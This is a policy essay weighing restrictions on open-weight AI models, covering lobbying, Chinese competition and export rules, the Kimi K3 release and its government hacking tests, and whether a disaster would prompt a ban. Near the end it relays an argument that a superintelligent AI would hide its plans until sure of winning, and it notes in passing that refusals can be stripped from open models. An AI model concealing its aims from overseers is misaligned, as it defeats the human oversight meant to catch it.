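After a restriction, legitimate users would lose more as their old models fell behind. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model usually peaks soon after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so users value newer versions. An attacker may have less need to upgrade, especially one making a pathogen, because a model's help with pathogens stays useful longer than its hacking skill does. In the worst case, a late restriction would keep better models from legitimate users while attackers still had one good enough for their purposes.

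### Large benefits or capture?

Defenders of open weights have a good reply to the charge that lobbyists will block any restriction. A policy that helps many people will naturally have many supporters. If 273 organisations object to a rule, the rule may be a bad one, and an official who backs down may be responding to information about its drawbacks.

Supporters of restrictions also face the charge of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve an industry instead of the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has argued that stricter scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest closed developers. Uren repeats a claim, from an unnamed source close to the administration, that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. Amodei denies that Anthropic wants one. He acknowledges that banning American companies from using Chinese open models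 would protect American developers from competition, and says it would do nothing to stop criminals.

Officials can distinguish real benefits from regulatory capture by looking first at people who would lose from a restriction but do not lobby. Scientists and public agencies in poorer countries use open models heavily and would struggle to replace them, but few signed the letter. Their losses are better evidence for the defenders' case than any argument from Nvidia.

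Officials should also subtract transfers of money from their estimate of a restriction's cost. If a restriction sent Lindy back to Claude, Lindy would pay far more, but much of the extra would be income for Anthropic. Society would lose the work that goes undone at the higher price and the privacy and control that users give up, which together are less than the rise in Lindy's bill. Nvidia's lost chip sales also overstate the loss to society, since buyers would spend some of the money on something else.

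The range of measures a group opposes also helps show why it opposes them. A company that runs a small model to sort its documents loses nothing if the government tests the most capable hacking models before release. If it campaigns against such a test anyway, it may fear that the rule will spread to small models, or it may be repeating its suppliers' arguments. It is unclear whether the signatories of the July letter would oppose such a test, because they rejected a prohibition without taking a position on mandatory testing.

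They could have a principled objection to Amodei's proposal. If the test judged open models without their safeguards, every sufficiently capable one might fail while closed models passed, and the test would amount to a ban on capable open models. Whether that is unfair depends on how much harm the models would do. The number of people who like using them is not evidence about that harm, just as the tens of millions of people who smoked in 1965 were not evidence that cigarettes were safe.

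## Does competition with China rule out acting?

The drawbacks of a restriction, and how much harm it can still prevent, depend partly on what other countries publish. Many supporters of open weights argue that the United States can't usefully restrict its own developers while Chinese companies give away better models. If they are right, no evidence of danger would justify an American restriction, because an equally dangerous model could always come from China. Officials could then test models for years without ever having a reason to act on the results.

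### The case against acting alone

An American ban on publishing weights would bind American developers but not Chinese ones. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of the risks that Chinese AI poses to American security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable models that anyone can download. In August 2026, Chinese companies had developed four of the five best open-weight models, according to the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2026).

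According to Raschka's lag figures, the best Chinese open model in early December, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 84 days of frontier progress ahead of the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. Kimi matched the best closed models of about 1 September, and Ergo matched those of about 9 June.

Ordinary users and attackers could both switch easily to Chinese models, which already account for 89% of American companies' spending on open models, according to a Menlo Ventures survey. Washington considered sanctions on Chinese developers in 2026, but these would not stop anyone from downloading their models. *Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street, adds that holding back one model does not contain its abilities, because several AI agents working together have reproduced those of a restricted frontier model.

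The switch could even make casual misuse easier. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites CAISI's tests of Chinese models (CNAS, 2026). One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all. Skilled users can remove refusals from any open model, so the difference matters mainly for people who don't know how to do this.

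The United States would also lose influence. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a cycle in which wide adoption leads developers to improve Chinese models, which leads to more adoption. By then, people had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, compares open weights to the subsidised equipment that once helped Chinese telecom companies enter developing countries. The weights cost almost nothing, but a country that adopts them needs chips, data centres and services, which China can sell.

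Chinese competition makes the earlier condition *p* > *C* / *H* harder to meet because it raises the cost of a restriction (*C*) and lowers the harm it could avert (*H*), possibly until no level of confidence (*p*) would justify one.

Events in June 2026 give some support to the claim that users leave. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against two closed Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and both went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street. Lawfare reports that the Japanese company Sakana then advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to adopt open-weight models. This marketing shows what rivals thought customers feared, but it is weaker evidence than customers leaving. The controls also hit closed models, whose users lost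 access overnight, whereas users who had already downloaded a model's weights could keep running it.

The argument's claim that the risk remains is weaker. If an American company wanted to publish a model as good as the best closed ones, a restriction would delay public access until a Chinese developer caught up. Based on the lags Raschka and AISI measured, that could take two to seven months, and defenders could use that time to fix flaws.

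For Ergo there would be no delay, because a better Chinese model was already public. For the same reason, NTIA's marginal-risk test would not justify restricting Ergo. So for now the competition argument mostly concerns a hypothetical American model better than its Chinese rivals. The larger uncertainty is whether China will keep publishing its models.

### What Xi Jinping said

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping made four points about international AI policy at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he was attending in person for the first time. According to the official summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), the first point was about openness and included a call to "encourage open source". The second was about keeping AI "secure and controllable", with early-warning and emergency systems and with humans always in charge.

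Some observers took the first point as a commitment to open weights. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, thought it merely restated existing policy, since Xi's 2023 initiative on AI governance contains a very similar line. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, had expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully settled on openness, because open models are its best selling point abroad. He also highlighted the ending, which the ministry's summary leaves out, where Xi quoted an old saying that a wise man adapts to changes and called for constant refinement of measures to "forestall loss of control". That phrase doesn't necessarily refer to AI escaping human control, because Chinese officials also use it for losing state or industrial control.

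*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces the phrase about open source to a 2017 plan that predates today's language models. Pairing open source with control follows an old habit of Chinese officials, who treat development and security as equally important and insist on both. Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance them.

Xi had sounded less optimistic nine days earlier, when he called AI an increasingly apparent "double-edged sword" in a speech to Chinese scientists on 8 July. Trivium China judged in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) that his tone had moved from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

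### Why Chinese companies publish, and what might stop them

The Chinese government could stop a company from publishing weights. Webster infers that officials considered DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable risks. They had reasons to accept those risks, since open releases put Chinese technology into other countries' software, bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and undercut the prices of American rivals. Open releases also help start-ups attract investors and staff. Companies short of chips struggle to serve millions of users while training their next model, and publishing the weights lets others do the serving.

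Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the policy, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and the best models can need hardware that costs millions of dollars. He takes other possibilities more seriously, including a cyber threat to China itself and a demonstration that AI can help make a pathogen. Even then, officials might order developers to keep dangerous material out of training data and still let them publish.

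Being behind also makes it easier for Beijing to wait. If American models are about six months ahead, Americans will probably meet any new danger first, and Chinese officials may expect to have time to block later Chinese releases. This is the same idea as NTIA's leading indicators, and it has the same weakness, since officials must still be willing to act on the warning.

Companies may also close models for their own reasons. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, a decision Webster attributes mainly to its large cloud business. It went back to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8, while seeking a share of the revenue from outside firms that host them.

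Webster suspects that waiting for Beijing to close its models may be a mistake similar to the one American scholars made when they spent years asking when a richer China would become a democracy.

### Announcement No. 48

By July, China's Commerce Ministry was discussing limits on overseas access to their AI models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Concern about American models such as Mythos had made Beijing keener to protect its own, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* adds that Beijing also wanted to keep Western companies from acquiring Chinese technology and start-ups. The ministry asked about letting foreigners use the models as a service but not download the weights. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS.

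On 16 October the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The limits for model weights include two trillion parameters and 10²⁶ training operations, the same number of operations as in Biden's executive order and the diffusion rule. Most downloads are of models with fewer than ten billion parameters, 1/200 of the parameter limit, so the proposal is aimed at very large models.

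The ministry's explanation, reported by 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, distinguishes several ways of taking a restricted model abroad.

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers the model through an API, website, app or online software | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the technology as open source | Automatic licence, almost at once |
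| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Eligible for an automatic licence |
| Installs the model elsewhere abroad, such as on a customer's servers | Ordinary export controls |

Technology that is already public, through open-source release or academic papers, would fall outside the controls altogether.

This resembles the oddity in the American diffusion rule. A Chinese company would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for one customer in Brazil, but would get an automatic licence to publish it for everybody, including that customer. The set of technologies the Chinese draft controls would also change over time. Once a company has published a technology, the controls no longer cover it, and the ministry plans to remove technologies from the catalogue when they stop being advanced.

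Another entry in the draft could matter more than the size limits. It would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, on the grounds that it could help non-state groups attack critical infrastructure. GLM-5.3 can build working attacks. A strict official might treat publishing such a model as a prohibited export, while a lenient one might allow it as a general-purpose model that happens to have this ability.

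The catalogue was still a draft in late October, and there is no sign of a final version since, but one part took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register with the ministry, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The ministry cites the Foreign Trade Law as the basis and says the purpose is to learn what companies want to export and to guard against potential risks.

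On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) calls this state approval, though the measure in force required only registration. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek, so the registration did not open foreign markets to it.

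### Fewer releases or automatic approval?

The Chinese government says little will change. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes Yuyuan Tantian's assurance that AI companies can continue commercialisation "as usual". The ministry also says companies will remain free to export the great majority of AI technologies.

Others expect the strongest models to disappear from public download. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, predicted this two weeks before the announcement. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later in October, treats the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open models. Such a shift would matter to countries that rely on open weights to avoid depending on foreign providers. In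 The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not shutting off the supply but is making clear that it can.

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the registration duty began. That is good evidence against an immediate clampdown, but weaker evidence about next year, because the two predictions differ over how officials will behave when a model alarms them. Automatic licences still pass through the ministry, and officials could make them less automatic for one class of model without creating a new system.

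China has therefore prepared more of a response than the United States has. It has named the responsible agency, relied on an existing law and started collecting notices of exports before deciding how strict to be. But it is as uncertain whether China would use these powers against a model as popular abroad as Kimi as it is whether the United States would use its own, so China's monitor-and-respond policy may never trigger either.

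### American pressure on Chinese releases

The United States can affect Chinese releases without China's agreement. Chinese developers have avoided the ban on importing advanced American chips by training models on those chips in data centres outside China. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule against this, as CNAS notes. The rule took effect three days later and requires exporters to get licences for advanced chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

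The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). If a new Moonshot model arrives two months behind the closed frontier, it will be eight months behind after six months without a successor, and fourteen months behind after a year. Other Chinese developers might fill the gap, though the rule affects them too.

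Khawam's point that export controls work only at the right chokepoints supports controlling chips, because a government can stop a chip shipment but not a download. But chip controls slow the development of all Chinese models, including harmless ones, and may not make Chinese companies publish fewer of them. Having fewer chips for serving customers gives those companies another reason to let other people run their models.

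The pressure may not last either. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group describes American policy as divided between trading controls away in a deal with China and enforcing them strictly, and considers a middle path more likely than either.

### What a rival's restraint is worth

If China did hold back its most dangerous models, an American restriction would avert more harm and sacrifice less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a danger has an expected harm of 50 units and an American restriction would lose 20 units of benefits at home. If China keeps publishing, the restriction averts only a tenth of the harm, and the United States loses another 30 units in users and influence. If China holds back too, the restriction averts all of the harm, and the additional loss is only the 10 units the United States might have gained by publishing alone.

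| | China keeps publishing | China holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm averted | 5 | 50 |
| Benefits lost at home | −20 | −20 |
| Users and influence lost or forgone | −30 | −10 |
| Net effect of restricting | −45 | +20 |

Let *r* be the chance that China holds back. Restricting is worthwhile if

20*r* − 45(1 − *r*) > 0

or *r* > 45/65, about 69%. A government that gives even odds to Chinese restraint should not restrict, although restraint by both countries would leave it better off than publication by both.

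The same arithmetic applies to how long China holds back. If harm and costs build up evenly and the American restriction stays in force throughout, China has to hold back for at least 69% of the period. If it stops after a few months, the United States still bears most of the costs and has only postponed the harm.

Chinese officials face a similar calculation and have reason to doubt Washington after its reversals in 2025. American officials have reason to doubt Beijing too, because a Chinese draft would make licences for open release automatic. Each side could reasonably put the chance of lasting restraint well below 69%, in which case neither would restrict, even if both would prefer mutual restraint.

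The United States and China would each know within hours if a company in the other country had published a forbidden model, so compliance would be much easier to check than under a secret weapons agreement. Narrow restrictions also need less trust. If the American government could lift a hold on the day a Chinese developer published an equivalent model, most of the hold's disadvantages would end as soon as its benefit did, and even a few months of Chinese restraint could be worth matching. The hold would also have to end if a developer in another country, such as France's Mistral, published an equivalent.

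Washington and Beijing have an opportunity to discuss this. The Chinese ministry wants dialogue on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control, and an American-Chinese dialogue on AI was approaching in July. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, saw the talks more as a change in the rivalry than as an easing of tension, with both governments tightening control over advanced models.

The Action Plan's promotion of American open models makes Chinese restraint less likely. If Chinese officials held back a dangerous model, they would expect American companies to compete for its users, just as American officials expect Chinese companies to do when the United States holds one back.

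## What did the US government do when Kimi K3 appeared?

American policy on open weights came closest to a real test in July 2026. On 16 July Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was nearly as good as the best closed American ones, and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. Before the release, American officials tested the model, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology and threatened sanctions. Moonshot published the weights on schedule, and the administration backed away from a ban, at least for now.

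### How capable was K3?

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), which made it the world's largest open model, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. It immediately took first place in Arena's ranking for front-end code (the part of a website or app that users see), which no Chinese model had led before. Arena is a site where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the front-end ranking, and placed above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking at roughly 40% lower cost.

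Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. It released the weights on 27 July. They take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so few people could run the model on their own equipment.

Building attractive web pages has little to do with how dangerous a model is, so the relevant evidence comes from CAISI and AISI, the American and British testing bodies. They tested K3 together and published the results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests.

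ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model at hacking. But K3 never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. One success in ten gives only a rough estimate of K3's success rate, but if the rate is 10%, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Against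 a real company, though, the failed attempts might set off alarms.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do.

Monitoring gave officials a usable assessment of K3 within a week, before anyone could download the model. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 later that summer took about five weeks and came after release. The K3 result still did not settle what to do. K3 was better at hacking than any earlier open model, so it added some marginal risk, but it was well behind the closed models that defenders and some attackers could already use. The government had published no threshold for judging whether a score of 32% was too high.

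### Four measures dropped in 2025

The administration had discussed restricting Chinese open models a year earlier. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, which relies on unnamed sources close to the administration, describes four proposals from 2025.

| Proposal | Intended effect | What became of it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Put several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List | Cut off American access without a licence | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened it in July |
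| Issue a security advisory on threats from Chinese laboratories | Discourage American companies from using their models | Security agencies issued an advisory in September, about copying |
| Make hosts liable by executive order | Let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches | Still available as an option in August |
| Write supply-chain rules | Use the Commerce Department's powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models | Still available as an option in August |

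Officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation killed all four. A leading one, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by July 2026, and those who put national security first had become more vocal. This is another effect of changing personnel, this time within a single administration and toward restriction.

None of the four would have prevented a Chinese company from publishing weights, because they were aimed at the Americans who use, host or supply the models. But they might have mattered in July 2026 if officials had finished any of them. If the hosting order had been in force, for example, American cloud companies would have had to decide on the day K3's weights appeared whether to accept liability for it. Instead, officials had to choose among ideas that the same administration had already rejected.

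The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which American exports need a licence. One of Axios' sources expected a listing to cut off American access to a laboratory's models, but Z.ai's experience suggests otherwise. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) says that Z.ai, which it calls by its other name, Zhipu, is on the list, yet Coinbase and Hugging Face both used the company's GLM-5.2 model. A listing makes it harder for a developer to buy American chips and services and may put off cautious customers, but it does not stop Americans from downloading the developer's models.

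### The accusations of copying

The public case against Moonshot was mostly about distillation. In an April memo to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, had accused mostly Chinese groups of distilling models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) explains that he described groups querying a closed model millions of times, through accounts that disguise who they are, and training their own model on the answers.

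In the week before K3's weights came out, Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model in this way. Bessent, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and State Department under secretary Jacob Helberg made similar claims of theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* quotes Bessent warning that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" if Chinese firms' copying crossed into theft.

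The accusation may be true, but Moonshot would have had little time to copy Fable 5. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), and it was offline for 18 days from 12 June. Customers could therefore use it for less than three weeks before K3 appeared, so any copying would have had to happen late in K3's development. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

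Kratsios defended legitimate distillation, which developers use to make smaller and cheaper models. This let the administration support open weights while accusing a company that published them. It also meant that the alleged offence was unrelated to how K3 could be misused. A rule against copying would punish a harmless model trained on stolen answers but not a dangerous one trained honestly. Copying is therefore a separate concern from misuse, Chinese influence and market concentration, with its own evidence.

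Congress was already moving in the same direction before K3. In April, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a bill that would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models and consider sanctions against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026).

### The debate and the retreat

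White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spent weeks debating how far to intervene, according to a New York Times report that cited more than half a dozen current and former officials in government and industry. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises the report. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. Officials also considered new Commerce Department rules and limits on the AI that federal agencies could use.

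According to that report, OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals on national security grounds. OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both had a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness. Brockman said he had not been part of any conversation with the administration about a ban, and Anthropic's chief executive denies advocating one. But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape".

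On the other side, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that two companies preparing to go public would persuade the White House to lock in their lead. They organised by private message, phone and video call, and argued that open models speed up both innovation and cyber defence. Their public campaign included the open letter of 24 July and an alliance for open security tools that grew to more than 230 members. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money, with security added on.

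David Sacks, still an influential outside adviser to the president, opposed restrictions. The day after the launch he called K3's success "concerning", but he blamed American controls rather than Chinese openness. He argued that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Two days later he accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

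The opponents also had a recent example of a useful Chinese model, because Hugging Face published its account of the July breach on the day Moonshot announced K3.

As late as 24 July, Uren expected the US to add some Chinese technology firms to the Entity List to protect American investment in AI. The administration did not do so. After the outcry from Silicon Valley, the Times reported, it turned to making American models more competitive. Lobbying was probably not the only reason. Xi Jinping was due to visit in September, and industry officials did not expect harsh measures before then. If the administration wanted a smooth visit, it had a reason to avoid such measures regardless of what the testers had found.

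### The August framework

In early August the White House finished a framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release. Companies can voluntarily submit closed models, which the government examines under agreed security terms. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the framework explicitly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

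The decision to exclude open models from pre-release review matters more than that clause. As a result, an American company preparing to publish the weights of a very capable model would not go through the federal test that a closed competitor could take.

Voluntary review was unlikely to work on Moonshot because it depends on companies wanting the government's favor, and one of Axios' sources said "China doesn't care about that". Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that, separately, officials were still negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models.

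Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed to have left open models out because it was more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expected the exemption to help Chinese companies, which the administration probably did not want.

The White House decided not to publish the framework. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that members of Congress criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". Secrecy may protect the details of tests, but it also keeps the framework from influencing anyone outside the negotiations. If the framework contains a capability threshold, a company choosing which model to build on cannot plan around it.

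### Why closed models were easier to reach

The same administration had acted much faster in June, when its export controls took Fable 5 and the related but more restricted Mythos 5 offline three days after Fable 5's launch. The White House then asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that Mythos 5 was restored first, for limited use, after Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress".

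Officials could do this because Anthropic, an American company, held the only copies of the models and served every customer from computers it controlled. A letter to Anthropic was enough to end access everywhere. Anthropic could also switch the models back on once the government was satisfied, so officials could act on a suspicion without committing to a permanent policy.

Moonshot is based in Beijing, so the US government has no power to stop it from publishing. American officials could only act on the company's customers and suppliers. That might still have some effect, because K3 is so large that most users would need a cloud company to run it for them. But a determined attacker could rent computers in another country, so a hosting ban would restrict law-abiding American companies much more reliably than criminals.

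Chinese developers may be giving the US government more leverage over them as they try to earn more from open models. The House Committee on Homeland Security reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Sanctions can block an agreement between an American company and a Chinese one more easily than they can block a free download.

The June limits also drew political criticism that may have made officials warier in July. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called them the way to "crash the U.S. AI market". The investor Mark Pincus, who owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but complained that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". K3 appeared within three weeks of Fable 5's return, and critics could then point to a Chinese rival that no American agency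 could hold back.

The models the government restricted in June were better at hacking than K3, so the difference in treatment doesn't show that it simply restricts closed models and leaves open ones alone. Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench in results eWeek published, while K3 scored 32% in the government's test. The scores come from different testers, but the gap is large. A rule restricting any model as capable as Mythos 5, open or closed, would also have let K3 through. However, the government had no such public rule, and the August framework exempts open models regardless of their ability.

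### What was left in late 2026

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published an advisory about Chinese companies copying American models. CyberScoop quotes its conclusion that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. The advisory brought back ideas from 2025 in a different form. The earlier proposal would have discouraged American companies from using Chinese models, while the advisory is mainly useful to companies whose models others copy.

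A source familiar with the government's discussions told Axios in July that the real pressure on Chinese models was "slower and more durable" than a ban. It consisted of rules on government purchasing, threats of an Entity List designation and campaigns aimed at American companies that use the models. Much of the pressure on American companies has come from two House committees, which began an investigation in April by writing to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, and continued it on 31 July, four days after K3's weights appeared. Airbnb replied that its AI ran overwhelmingly on American models and that it used a few Chinese ones only through approved American providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

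Congress has found it easier to limit the government's purchases of AI than companies' use of it. In June 2025, members of both parties introduced a bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*. Section 1532 of the defence act for 2026 then barred the Pentagon from using DeepSeek and AI from certain adversary countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

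Two further procurement measures were before Congress in late 2026: H.R. 10670 in the House and Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). K3 did not prompt the Senate measure, because the Armed Services Committee had reported the bill on 15 June, a month before the launch. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but only the committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 3 December members of Congress were still negotiating over chip controls in the bill (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, December 2026).

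The defence bill is a promising vehicle because Congress passes one every year. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) points out that Congress used the 2019 act to keep the Chinese telecom companies Huawei and ZTE out of government systems. It also shows how slowly the bill's AI provisions can work. The 2026 act gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing the AI models it uses, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. If open models stay four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, they will have passed today's best closed models well before then.

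Procurement rules also cover only a small part of the market. They would not have stopped Cursor from building on a Kimi model or Lindy from switching to DeepSeek, although companies that sell to the government might avoid Chinese models to be safe. Another bill, which advanced in Congress in September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill is closer to the Action Plan's policy than to a restriction.

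The House committees published their findings on 20 November. Their chairmen compared Chinese open models with Huawei's equipment, which a congressional committee called a threat in 2012. Small and rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. "The response came far too late," the chairmen wrote. The comparison supports the argument that dependence makes a later response more expensive. It gives less support to the claim that a response will never come, because Congress did eventually pay to remove the equipment. A government could not do the same with model weights, since nobody knows where all the copies are.

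The two chairmen recommend building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running, sharing information about threats, penalizing illicit copying, and setting lasting rules with allies. Both are Republicans and will lose their posts when Democrats take over the House in January, so the recommendations will need new sponsors.

### How hard a test was K3?

The case fits the critics' prediction in several ways. Officials detected a new capability in time and took K3 seriously enough to discuss sanctions at cabinet level, but they backed down after companies that benefit from open models organised in opposition. They had no policy tool ready, and the one they mentioned most often, the Entity List, would not have kept the weights off American computers.

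But a well-designed policy might also have left K3 alone. No official had found it too dangerous to publish. Its hacking ability was far below that of the models the government had limited in June, and neither the accusations against Moonshot nor the administration's main threat depended on that ability. Sacks and the technology companies thought a ban would be wrong even if it worked, because it would help a few closed companies and deprive defenders of useful tools.

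The lack of a ban is only weak evidence about whether the government would ever restrict an open model. As an invented example, if the government would never do so, the chance of no ban in a case like this might be 95%. If it would restrict a truly dangerous model, the chance might be 80%. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that the government would never restrict an open model at 54%. If K3 had matched Mythos 5 at hacking, a government willing to act would have been much less likely to do nothing. If that lowered the 80% to 30%, the same person should move to 76%.

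GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, was closer to that harder case, and CAISI called it the most capable open model at hacking so far. No ban followed, though people still disagreed about how much harm it would do. Bessent's threat against Moonshot would have been useless against Z.ai, because it was already on the Entity List.

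## Would a serious incident force the government to act?

Officials considered sanctions over Kimi K3 and took no action over GLM-5.3, but no public disaster followed either release. Some people who expect open weights to become dangerous think a disaster would immediately change the politics, and the government would then act even if it had not prepared.

Scott Alexander made this argument in August 2026 in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He is neutral about restricting open weights now but doubts they can last.

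### The case for waiting

Alexander argues that people resent even small sacrifices to prepare for a disaster, but after the first incident they resent anyone who urges restraint. His examples are September 11, COVID and the Hugging Face breach. He therefore considers campaigning for early action thankless, and would save it for dangers where waiting for the first "foreshock" would be too late.

He puts a takeover by superintelligent AI in that group, because a capable adversary would hide its plans until it was sure of winning. He excludes criminals who use open models to break into computers. He expects them to do billions of dollars of damage, victims to sue, and then "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". He finds it implausible that the government would do nothing while the internet collapsed.

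Biological attacks frighten him more, but he notes that most bioterrorists are very bad at it. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero, and agents such as anthrax and ricin do not scale to mass killing. AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an anthrax campaign that would have killed one person will kill two. He expects a ban as soon as that happens.

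The anthrax letters of 2001 give some support to the idea that a serious incident would force the government to act. They killed five people, and within a year Congress had tightened the rules on who could handle dangerous pathogens. But the letters arrived just after September 11, when lawmakers were already rewriting the country's security laws.

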